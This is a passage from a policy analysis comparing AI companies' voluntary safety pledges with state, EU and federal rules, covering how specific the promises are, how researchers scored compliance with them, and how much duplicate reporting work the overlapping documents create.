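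OpenAI's proposal differs on that last point. It would write the common elements of the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws long before the federal system is ready, because some of the tests the system depends on don't exist yet. Companies would then have fewer legal duties than they do now until the system was ready.

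### Do pledges prepare the way for law, or delay it?

The content of state laws gives fairly strong support to the view that pledges prepare the way for law. California and New York cite companies' voluntary frameworks as a reason to legislate, and they require the same measure that companies had promised in Seoul. As early as 2024, Amazon's Shannon Kellogg said the White House commitments had "really served as a foundation" for work with policymakers, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

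Existing promises also make it harder for companies to claim that a law would be unworkable. Gounardes and Bores (2025) made this argument in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* while their bill was awaiting Hochul's signature. They wrote that if Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI could sign the EU code, basic safeguards were clearly possible.

Broken or half-kept promises may have helped the case for legislation even more. A year after the White House event, Transformer reported that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws, for example, excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although Meta said it tested for related hacking abilities. Bores later justified the RAISE Act by saying that companies' behaviour "didn't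 add up to those commitments".

The pledges probably influenced the form of these laws more than whether they passed. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53, in 2024, before most of the Seoul signatories had published a framework. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House pledges.

The claim that pledges delay law is harder to test, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without them. The timing fits the claim, since almost two and a half years passed between the first pledges and SB 53 taking effect, and there is still no federal law more than three years after those pledges. But the opponents of these laws mostly gave reasons that don't depend on the pledges. Hochul wanted more specific rules, and the group that campaigned against Bores warned of a patchwork of state laws and of losing to China. Governor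 JB Pritzker of Illinois gave another explanation that doesn't depend on the pledges, telling reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois.

There is better evidence that some companies prefer pledges to laws. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE Act would create "layers of busy work". Both companies had made the White House and Seoul pledges, which the bill largely repeated, according to Bores. They may have had fair objections to its wording, and the version they opposed had much higher penalties than the final one. Even so, a government can't assume that a company will accept a law requiring what it has already promised.

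A more convincing worry is that pledges limit what the laws require. Before the 2026 amendments weakened New York's bill, Bores said the state was already holding companies "to even less than what they promised". Legislators who present a law as making companies keep their word can answer the charge that it requires too much, but they will then find it hard to add requirements that companies never agreed to. Illinois shows that it can be done, because it requires audits, while the Seoul commitments had left outside scrutiny optional.

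The sponsors of the three state laws have since gone back to seeking voluntary commitments. In their September 2026 statement, Bores and colleagues called on all frontier laboratories to agree among themselves on a framework that would slow development until safety research catches up and that outside parties could verify. They wrote that this would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

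## Whether each new document makes the promises more specific

Newer documents are not reliably more specific than older ones. Promises to report incidents became much more exact between 2023 and 2026, mainly because legislators wrote them into law. Promises about risk thresholds have changed little since the Seoul summit. The White House pledges covered the protection of model weights in some detail, but the four commitments in the 2026 US accord omit it. There is little evidence that companies keep exact promises better than vague ones.

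### Six checks for a specific promise

A promise is specific if an outsider can read it and answer six questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. Which models does the promise cover?
4. By when must they act?
5. What evidence must they produce?
6. To whom must they report?

A promise can specify some details and omit others. The US accord, for example, names six companies and now sets a date by which they must hire auditors, but as Stan points out, it sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

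The table below applies the checks to the sharing of information about incidents, in the White House pledges and in California's SB 53.

| Check | White House, 2023 | California SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The companies that signed | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| What | "Work toward" sharing information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Report critical safety incidents, which the law defines |
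| Which models | No limit | Models above the same 10²⁶ limit |
| By when | No date | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Evidence | None | The date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies |
| To whom | A forum of the companies' choice, and governments "as appropriate" | The state's emergency services office |

SB 53 is more specific than the White House pledge on every check except the first, where the pledge has a list of names, but it covers less. A company that discovers a new way to get round its model's safeguards has something to share under the pledge, while under SB 53 it usually has nothing to report unless someone is hurt.

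### Four promises in seven documents

The next table follows four promises through the main documents. It includes only the wording that determines what a company has to do.

| Document | Outside testing | Risk thresholds | Model weights | Incident sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "Independent domain experts" help test major public releases within scope | None | Access only for staff "whose job function requires it", secure storage, an insider threat programme | "Work toward" sharing information through a forum |
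| G7 code, 2023 | "Independent external testing", in particular before release | None, only an aim to avoid "unreasonable risks" | Similar measures, plus regular reviews and protection for servers and datasets | Adds "reporting of incidents", without a deadline |
| Seoul, 2024 | External red teaming is in a list of best practices; companies also explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Each company sets and publishes its own by February 2025 | One item in a list of existing best practices | Information sharing is in the same list |
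| EU code, July 2025 | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Each company sets risk tiers and shares them with the AI Office | Each company names the attackers that its security should stop | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Describe the use of outside assessors | Each company publishes its own and must follow its framework | Describe the security measures and follow them | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
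| OECD version 2.0, May 2026 | A box for "independent third-party red teaming" | Describe thresholds, or whatever the organisation uses instead | Boxes for particular security measures | "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable", with follow-up questions |
| US accord, September 2026 | Hire an auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026 to check internal controls | None | Not among the four commitments | Not among the four commitments |

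### Where the promises became more exact

Incident sharing has gained the most detail. The White House text for the September 2023 signatories does not contain the word "incident". The G7 code added the word three months after the first pledges, but weakened much of the surrounding language. It uses "as appropriate", "where appropriate" or a close variant 16 times, compared with twice in the shorter White House text. One of the 16 applies to sharing information with public authorities, so a company could decide not to tell any authority.

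The EU code and California's SB 53 introduced reporting deadlines, but different events trigger them. The EU code classes the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies must report within five days. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The promises about outside testing did not become steadily more specific. The White House pledge makes clear which releases need testing by outside experts, but sets no minimum for the experts' number, time or independence. The G7 code adds that testing should happen "at several checkpoints" in a system's life. In Seoul, the companies listed external red teaming as a best practice but did not specify which releases need it. Their separate commitment on outside participation requires them only to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

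The EU code is the most specific of the seven on this promise. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they search early and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could become a loophole because few organisations have the skills to test, for example, whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons.

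The US accord has the clearest date, but under the text that Free Press Journal quotes, outsiders examine a company's controls instead of its models. An auditor might learn only that the company ran its own tests on schedule, whereas an expert who spends two weeks trying to make a model help with an attack learns something about the model. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." The accord obliges its signatories, at least morally, to undergo an outside assessment, but an auditor who finds a problem cannot delay a release.

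### Where they stalled or lost detail

The promises on thresholds were most specific at Seoul. The White House pledges had no thresholds, and the G7 code has only the aim that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks". In the Seoul text, a named group of companies agreed to set thresholds by a deadline. None of the later documents in the table defines what level of danger is too high. They either leave that to each company or omit thresholds.

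In the EU, a company must show its criteria to the AI Office, and in California it risks a fine for ignoring its own framework. These rules improved the checks on evidence and on who receives it. But two companies can still set very different limits for the same danger and both comply. The US government's threshold for hacking ability avoids this problem because one agency sets it for everyone, though it is part of a classified process, so outsiders can't use it to judge a company.

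The wording on model weights was unusually concrete from the start. The White House text treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and lists three measures. Its main weakness is the vague phrase "appropriately secure environment", which the G7 copied. Neither text specifies the attacker, and a locked-down server that stops a careless employee may not stop a foreign intelligence agency. The EU code fills this gap by requiring companies to name the attackers they are defending against, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state.

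The Seoul signatories reduced the security of model weights to one item in a list, and the accord omits it. The accord's signatories may still treat it as one of the "robust internal controls" that Duball quotes, but the four commitments do not require this. Five of the six had promised the White House specific security measures in 2023, so the newest pledge to an American president is less specific on this subject than the oldest.

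The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are even vaguer. LaCasse describes ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, published in the same week that dates were added to the accord. Two of the latest pledges thus moved in opposite directions on specificity, and Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both.

### A detailed question is not a detailed duty

On some subjects, the OECD's questionnaire is more detailed than any of the other six documents. In question 3, the OECD asks whether an organisation can receive or share incident reports. Organisations that can do so then mark, in a table of 12 kinds of recipient from regulators and auditors to the media, whether each has access always or only when relevant. No law in the table above covers possible recipients as thoroughly, but a company that shares no reports can select "No".

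The documents differ in whether they only ask about outside testing or require it. A company that has never let an outsider test its models would leave a box empty on the OECD's form. Under SB 53, it would have to address the subject in its framework, but could probably comply by disclosing that it uses no outside assessors. Under the EU code, it would need to qualify for an exception, and under the US accord, it would have to hire an outside assessor.

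The distinction also applies to laws. Many of the most detailed provisions in SB 53 require a company to describe its practices but let the company decide what those practices are.

A more detailed question can also make the answer harder to use. Version 2.0 lets organisations tick a box to say they have contractually "delegated" the protection of weights to a model or infrastructure provider. This makes sense for a hospital that rents a chatbot, but a reader would then have to find out who the provider is and whether it has filed its own report.

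Asking companies questions helps with evidence, which is where the early pledges were weakest. Wang and colleagues had to search through hundreds of company documents to learn whether companies had kept their White House promises, because there was no standard form to read.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the pledges

The White House commitments do not specify what a company must show to have kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each taken word for word from the text. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, for 480 scores in total. A company received one point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Press reports and leaks did not count.

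One indicator covers the promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. Because "empowering" is vague, the researchers wrote a two-part test. The company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

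Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges. If two people who have studied the text closely differ on about a quarter of the pairs, companies and officials can easily differ too.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These top six were also the only signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten, of which Apple scored lowest at 13%.

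The overall average in Wang and colleagues' study is 52% in the abstract on the proceedings page, 53% in the longer preprint and 54% in the conference paper's abstract. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

The average score for weight security varies more, from 17% in the abstracts, which put 11 companies at zero, to 23% in the main text. The difference comes from Palantir's score. A results table gives Palantir all three points, which produces the 23% average, but the text lists it among the 11 companies with none, which produces 17%. The lower figure fits the rest of the text better, since Wang and colleagues write that only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Either way, weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments.

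### Disclosure is not the same as conduct

The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reports, obliged companies to publish anything about a model. A company could guard its weights well, keep quiet about it for security reasons and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that at least one company had disclosed something on every weight-security indicator, so the others could probably reveal more without making their weights easier to steal.

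Companies averaged 34% on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for this low average, because a reward scheme can't attract reports if nobody knows about it. A company that disclosed no suitable scheme probably didn't have one.

Some points were also too easy to earn:

- Eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and all eight received full marks for marking such content. Leaving these companies out of that one commitment would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%.
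- All 16 companies received the point for joining a forum on safety, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.
- Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The companies also had different amounts of time to carry out their pledges before the cut-off. The first seven, which signed in July 2023, had about 17 months, the next eight had about 15, and Apple had five. Apple's 13% is therefore hard to compare with the rest. The two-month difference between the first and second groups explains much less of the gap between their averages of 69% and 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the early signatories' business better, which is plausible because the White House wrote them with those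 companies.

A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models before July 2023. Separating the effect of a promise from what a company would have done anyway requires knowing its practices when it signed. It would help if companies reported, six months after signing, what they had done for each commitment, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

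### Other checks on the companies

A year after the first pledges, two news outlets, Transformer and MIT Technology Review, had made rougher checks. For MIT Technology Review, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. Wang and colleagues' own results largely agree with Heikkilä's.

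Later researchers have mostly scored other documents. Stelling and colleagues, METR and Zhu all studied the Seoul frameworks. None of them rescored companies on the 30 White House indicators, so their results cannot show whether companies have improved since 2024. Stelling and colleagues' median of 18% cannot be compared directly with Wang's 53%, because they used criteria far stricter than anything companies had promised.

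The rankings are easier to compare than the percentages. Anthropic came first in one study and second in the other. Cohere came last among the twelve frameworks and scored below average on the White House pledges. This suggests that both studies measured real differences between companies, although both relied on what companies had written down.

### Whether companies keep vague pledges less well

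Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, partly because companies and the public are likely to read a vague pledge differently. Their scores do not support the further claim that companies keep vague pledges less well than precise ones. The table lists the eight commitments by average score.

| Commitment | Average score | How exact the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of AI-generated content | 92% | Fairly exact about the content and the tools |
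| Public reports | 64% | Fairly exact, with a list of contents |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Vague |
| Information sharing | 53% | Exact about joining a forum, vague about what to share |
| Red teaming | 35% | Exact about subjects, vague about how much testing |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Vague |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | Fairly exact about the method, vague about which flaws count |
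| Model weights | 17% or 23% | Exact about three measures |

The two vaguest commitments have scores in the middle of the range, while the exact ones score near the top or bottom. Weight security has some of the most concrete wording but the lowest score.

The scoring method partly explains this. Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, so vagueness probably raised scores. In Transformer's report, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a project assessing AI companies, said the pledge on rewards was so loosely worded that a scheme that "excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A company can hardly break a promise that vague, so counting broken promises will make vague pledges look better than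 they are.

Exact wording makes it easier to see when a company has kept only part of a commitment. Seven companies showed that they red-teamed their own models, and eight showed that they used outside experts, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every subject on the White House's list. Without the list, several more companies would have appeared to keep the whole commitment.

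How burdensome a promise is for the company seems to predict the scores better than its wording does. The commitment on public reports is a good test because it lists several items to report in similar detail. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising, but only five reported the results of their safety evaluations. Similarly, every company had joined a forum, but only two had an arrangement to share non-public information about risks with the government.

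The Seoul commitments offer some evidence that specific promises help, at least when they specify a date, since companies published a cluster of frameworks around the February 2025 deadline. The deadline had less effect on the frameworks' content, and three of the twelve lacked the capability thresholds that the companies had promised.

Specific promises are useful mainly because outsiders can tell when a company has broken one, and this is true even if companies keep them no more often than vague ones.

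### Would early detail have fixed the wrong practices?

The best argument for vague pledges is that nobody knew in 2023 what a good safety test looked like. The White House text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry". If officials had prescribed particular tests, companies might have kept running them for years after better ones existed, or treated a pass as proof of safety. Several people told Transformer that the pledges were a good first step because they were quick and flexible and let policymakers watch prototypes of a policy in action before choosing one.

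Some of the early details were soon outdated or incomplete. The White House replaced the July 2023 scope clause, which named specific models, within two months. The commitment on marking content left out text, although chatbots were already producing large amounts of it.

However, this argument applies mostly to what a company must do and, to some extent, to which models the promise covers. It is much weaker for the other checks. Officials did not need to know the best way to test a model to ask for a list of the tests a company had run, a date for publishing it and the name of the office that should receive it. Uncertainty about methods makes this information more valuable, because researchers can compare approaches only if companies disclose them.

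Wang and colleagues also answer the objection that a detailed pledge would be too long for the public to read. They suggest that a pledge can be precise and still make sense to the public, though the finer details may need to go into appendices or supporting documents. They point to a later set of White House pledges, from 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different obligations because they run different kinds of platform.

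## Whether the accumulation of documents reduces or multiplies duplicate work

New documents add work for the companies they cover, but usually much less than their number suggests. A developer can use one safety framework under several sets of rules, as OpenAI already does. Incident reports are harder to reuse because each authority needs its own filing. Officials have tried to cut duplicate work in several ways, but the American clauses that would let a federal report replace a state one are narrow, and New York's has not taken effect yet.

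### Three kinds of duplication

People who complain about duplication may mean any of three problems:

- Two documents contain the same duty. Companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and California's SB 53 requires one.
- Two authorities need the same evidence in different formats. A developer may summarise its red teaming in a public report, tick boxes about it for the OECD and describe it at length to the EU's AI Office.
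- Two authorities make demands that no single action can satisfy. For example, one might require a company to publish something that the other requires it to keep secret.

When a second document repeats a duty, it adds almost no work for a company that already complies. The company's lawyers have to check that the new text matches the first, but nobody has to write a second framework. Different formats and conflicting demands add work even for a company that already complies.

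Different reporting deadlines rarely conflict, because a company can meet them all by following the shortest one. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York will allow 72 hours, so a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

Real conflicts among these documents seem rare, partly because their drafters included ways to avoid them. The RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, lets a developer black out parts of a published document to comply with any other federal or state law.

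The US government's unpublished review framework could conflict with the EU code, because the limits on staff access that Nolan reported might apply in the same weeks that a developer needs the model for tests it has promised under the code. The American review is voluntary, so a company could refuse it or reschedule its EU tests, but either choice might harm the company.

### One developer under five documents

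Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the US accord. All three have answered the OECD's questionnaire and are large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply. The table shows what the five documents require of such a developer. The last column marks where the developer can use one document of its own to meet several requirements.

| Act | Seoul | OECD version 2.0 | EU code | SB 53 | US accord | Can one document serve several? |
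|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Publish one with thresholds | Describe thresholds or other criteria | Write one and share it with the AI Office | Publish one and follow it | No framework, only a roadmap for controls | Yes: Seoul, SB 53 and much of the EU code, with passages reused for the OECD |
| Publish a model report | In a list of best practices | State whether reports exist and link to them | Send a report on each model to the AI Office | Publish one with each new model | None | Partly: one public report serves SB 53 and the OECD, but the AI Office needs more detail |
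| Report an incident | No numbered commitment | Describe the process, not each incident | Report to the authorities, within two or five days for some types | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours in an emergency | Not among the four commitments | Rarely: the facts are the same, but the filings are separate |
| Obtain outside evaluation | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Tick a box | Use independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Describe how the company uses outside assessors | Hire an auditor or evaluator to check controls | Partly: one model test serves the first four, but the accord needs a check of controls |

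Reuse works best for frameworks, largely because SB 53 leaves their form open. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". This makes it easier for a company to publish a weak framework, but it also spares a company with a good one from rewriting it to fit a template.

Model reports are nearly as easy to reuse. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists the release date, languages, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments among the contents of an SB 53 report. Developers already put most of this in a system card, the document many publish with a new model to describe its abilities and test results. The RAISE Act explicitly lets a developer comply by including the required information in a system card.

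Incident reports overlap less often than the number of laws suggests, because different events trigger them. For example, the EU code requires a company to report a theft of model weights, but the New York and California laws usually require a report only if someone is hurt. When both state laws apply, a company could send both states the same text, because their incident forms have the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

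Deciding which rules apply is the harder work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single internal plan that covers a broad range of safety incidents. Staff investigate an incident once, then check whether any law or voluntary commitment calls for a report. This avoids a separate investigation for each authority, but staff still have to compare the facts with every definition.

The documents' requirements overlap least on outside evaluation. An expert's test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack provides evidence for the EU code, and the company can mention the test in its SB 53 report. But the test doesn't establish whether the company's internal controls work, which the auditor under the US accord has to assess. One firm could do both jobs, but they would still be separate work. The accord's audit may overlap more with the yearly audits that Illinois will require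 from 2028, if companies choose auditors who also meet the state's independence rules.

### An illustration of what reuse can save

A simple model shows when reuse is worthwhile. The numbers below are invented and don't estimate any company's costs.

Suppose a company faces *k* documents. Each takes *s* hours of work common to all of them, such as describing how the company tests its models, and *u* hours of work specific to that document. A company that starts from scratch every time spends *k*(*s* + *u*) hours.

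If the company does the shared work once, it has to spend *t* hours adapting the result to each document, so the total is *s* + *k*(*u* + *t*) hours.

With five documents, 100 hours of shared work, 30 of unique work and 20 of adaptation:

- Separate reports take 5 × (100 + 30) = 650 hours.
- Reuse takes 100 + 5 × (30 + 20) = 350 hours.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives a saving of (*k* − 1)*s* − *kt*, or 300 hours here. The unique work cancels out because the company has to do it either way. Reuse stops saving time when adaptation reaches 80 hours per document. With two documents, that threshold would be 50 hours, so reuse becomes more attractive as documents accumulate.

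Even with reuse, a sixth document adds 50 hours of work under these assumptions, compared with 130 without it. If legislators copied an existing law closely enough to cut the unique work and the adaptation to five hours each, the sixth document would add 10 hours. Copying can therefore save nearly as much work as a clause that accepts one law in place of another.

The model leaves out updates, which may matter more than the first report. A company that changes its shared text has to check the change against every document that relies on it, and those documents are updated on different schedules. The OECD's rules call for a new report at least every 12 months, and New York will require a review of the framework at least once a year. Both states expect summaries of internal risks every three months unless a company arranges another schedule.

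### How OpenAI and Anthropic reuse their frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest example of one document serving several authorities. It is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI combined the two definitions so that "systemic" risk covers both California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk.

Much of the content also comes from an older voluntary document. For example, the second tier for biological and chemical risk has nearly the same test as the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

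However, OpenAI plans to keep the old framework alongside the new one, and acknowledges that they overlap. It explains that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently, and doesn't depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model. These are sensible reasons for a separate policy, but readers now have to compare two documents to learn what OpenAI has promised.

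Anthropic similarly uses its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for the risks it considers most important and puts legal requirements that "exceed or differ" from the policy into separate documents. The main one is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic describes as largely "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the policy's third version, lists the framework among the public documents the company uses to meet requirements in California, New York and the EU.

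If these accounts are accurate, both companies had done most of the shared work before the laws required it. Both have an interest in presenting themselves as early adopters, but their voluntary policies do date back to 2023, which supports their accounts. A company that published nothing after Seoul would have to do this work for the first time to comply with SB 53, so it would not be duplicating anything.

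Combining documents can also make a promise written for one set of rules enforceable under another. In its combined framework, OpenAI follows the EU code's rule on acceptable risk and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high unless it adds sufficient safeguards. SB 53 contains no such rule, but it requires a company to follow its own framework, so California could probably fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that the company included because of the EU code. This gives the public some extra protection, although OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep documents separate, despite the extra work.

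### Mapping, links and published comparisons

The OECD recognised the problem of duplicate work before its questionnaire opened. According to the UK government, the OECD's plan after the 2024 pilot was to map existing AI reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication and streamline efforts, where possible". The plan did not commit the OECD to publishing the mapping or to accepting any other report in place of its own.

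The OECD describes the current questionnaire as aligned with related initiatives, including risk management frameworks and OECD due diligence guidance. A company that has set thresholds under the Seoul commitments can describe them in Question 1A without inventing new ones. But alignment saves only part of the work, because the company still has to complete the form.

Some questions within the form also overlap. The OECD asks in question 5 which standards an organisation uses to identify and assess risks, and in question 25 which it uses for risk management and governance. Both questions list ISO standards, the US framework from NIST and industry best practices, so many organisations will probably give much the same answer twice. Questions 4 and 12 both cover bounties for reported flaws. In question 2, the OECD asks twice whether national AI safety institutes are involved.

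Linking to existing documents is a more practical way to save work. Several questions allow it, and for some, such as the one on usage statistics, a link can replace a description. About a third of the reports that Bogen and colleagues read relied heavily on links. This saves companies work, but readers have to find the answer in another document.

Outside groups have also published comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes a table that compares measures from the EU code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with columns for three Chinese developers. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) does the same for safeguards and cybersecurity.

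A company could use such a table to find which parts of its framework already address the EU code and which parts need more work. But no regulator has to accept the institute's reading, and the comparisons go out of date quickly. The November 2025 tables use version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 three months later.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code and partly on features that existing company policies share. METR put it in the public domain, so any company can copy the wording and fill in the gaps. This could save a newcomer a lot of drafting, but a company could also copy a good framework without building the tests and safeguards it describes. METR warns that the template may not fully follow the code.

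### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause could save more work than a template, but the existing clauses cover much less than companies have asked for.

California's clause, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, applies only to incident reports. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least "substantially equivalent" to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. New York copied this arrangement but changed it in one important way.

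| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can stand in for the normal rules | Federal incident rules that the state designates | Federal incident rules that the state designates | The EU's own Code of Practice |
| Duties covered | Incident reports | Incident reports | Duties for models with systemic risk |
| What the company does | Declares its intent and follows the federal rules | The same, and sends New York a copy of each federal report | Signs the code and follows it |
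| When the provision applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |

In New York, a company would not have to write a second report, but it would still have to send the state a copy of the first. This gives the state the information with almost no extra work for the company. California can accept federal rules that do not require any report to the state. If it does, its officials might learn of an incident only from federal officials.

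Neither state's clause covers the regular summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models. The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists these summaries as a separate duty. A company will have to send them to both states even if both accept a federal incident report.

The clauses have probably saved little work so far. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company can be using its clause yet. California's law is in force, but Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier AI that the state could designate. A federal guidance document would also qualify if it were strict enough.

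The EU provision is already useful, since several large developers have signed the code. But it applies within only one legal system, and it doesn't make compliance with SB 53 count as compliance with EU law. A company that stays outside the code could perhaps offer a framework it wrote for California as evidence, but it would still have to convince the European authorities.

The expiry clause in the White House pledges is an older device of this kind, but no law has clearly triggered it, so it has not yet reduced anyone's work.

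So far, the state laws have been brought together more by states copying each other's text than by states accepting compliance with another state's law as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the 2026 amendments as "potentially easing some multistate compliance challenges". They made New York's text resemble California's, so that one framework and one model report could satisfy both laws. New York did not agree to accept California's filings, and the RAISE Act describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws.

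### What the work costs

The debate over duplication includes few numbers. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to California asking it to avoid duplicate rules. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not estimate the hours or money involved.

The participants in the OECD's first round may be a better source because they have completed a form. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, summarises their feedback and describes benefits within their organisations, but gives no figure for the time they spent. The optional question on staff time and expenses in version 2.0 could help if enough organisations answer it and count the same activities.

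A useful estimate of duplicate work would separate safety work from paperwork. Red teaming a frontier model may take specialists months, but a responsible developer would do it even if no authority asked for the results. Only the time spent describing the tests again for another authority is duplicate work. A company that counts the tests as compliance will report a very large burden even if it fills in only one form.

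New York's law creates one cost that a company can't reduce by reusing documents. Large frontier developers must pay a share of the state's costs of administering the Act, although the Act doesn't set an amount. They must also file a statement with their addresses, their main owners and three contact people, and renew it at least every two years. The statement is probably quick to prepare. The payments could matter more, especially if other states also required them, because a company would then help fund several offices that review much the same documents.

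### The case for one report to many authorities

Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU code or a similar framework, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that the EU code already contained requirements like those California was considering. He also wrote that national bodies can carry out reviews that a state can't, including tests that need secret information and national security expertise.

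The argument about expertise is convincing for tests of hacking ability or weapons knowledge. It is less relevant to SB 53, which doesn't depend on California running such tests. The law requires companies to explain how they handle risks, and a state office can receive that explanation without classified knowledge.

The proposal also had a serious weakness in that it would have treated a company as compliant once it signed the EU code, even if it didn't follow it. An agreement with a federal agency could be an even poorer substitute. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI covered evaluating models for national security risks, which doesn't give the public a safety framework or require a company to report incidents.

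*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, objected that the EU code is voluntary and only helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. This is correct, but the duties behind the code are binding. The larger problem for California is that only European authorities could enforce those duties, and California would have no remedy if they were lenient.

California's final law, SB 53, gave OpenAI much less than it wanted. It accepts federal rules only for incident reports and doesn't recognise the EU code. OpenAI then wrote one framework for both California and the EU, which suggests that the lack of formal equivalence was less of an obstacle than Lehane implied in his letter. OpenAI may still have spent a lot of time checking that the framework satisfied both.

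In June 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed a single federal law, which Khan examines. This law would reduce duplication among the states more than any equivalence clause, but it would leave the EU code, the voluntary pledges and the OECD's questionnaire in place.

### Smaller firms and fixed costs

Paperwork falls hardest on small companies because much of it takes the same time whatever a company's size. In the illustration above, even the quicker option takes 350 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work for one person. That might force a start-up with five employees to delay a product, though it would barely affect a company with thousands.

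OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* states, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI is not an early-stage team, so a small company's own records would be better evidence. But the argument isn't obviously self-serving, because an exemption for small developers would help some of OpenAI's potential rivals.

Existing laws already address much of this objection, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. New York originally defined large developers by computing costs, and Morrison Foerster notes that the switch to revenue narrowed the group. A smaller company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold still has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but few small companies can afford that much computing power.

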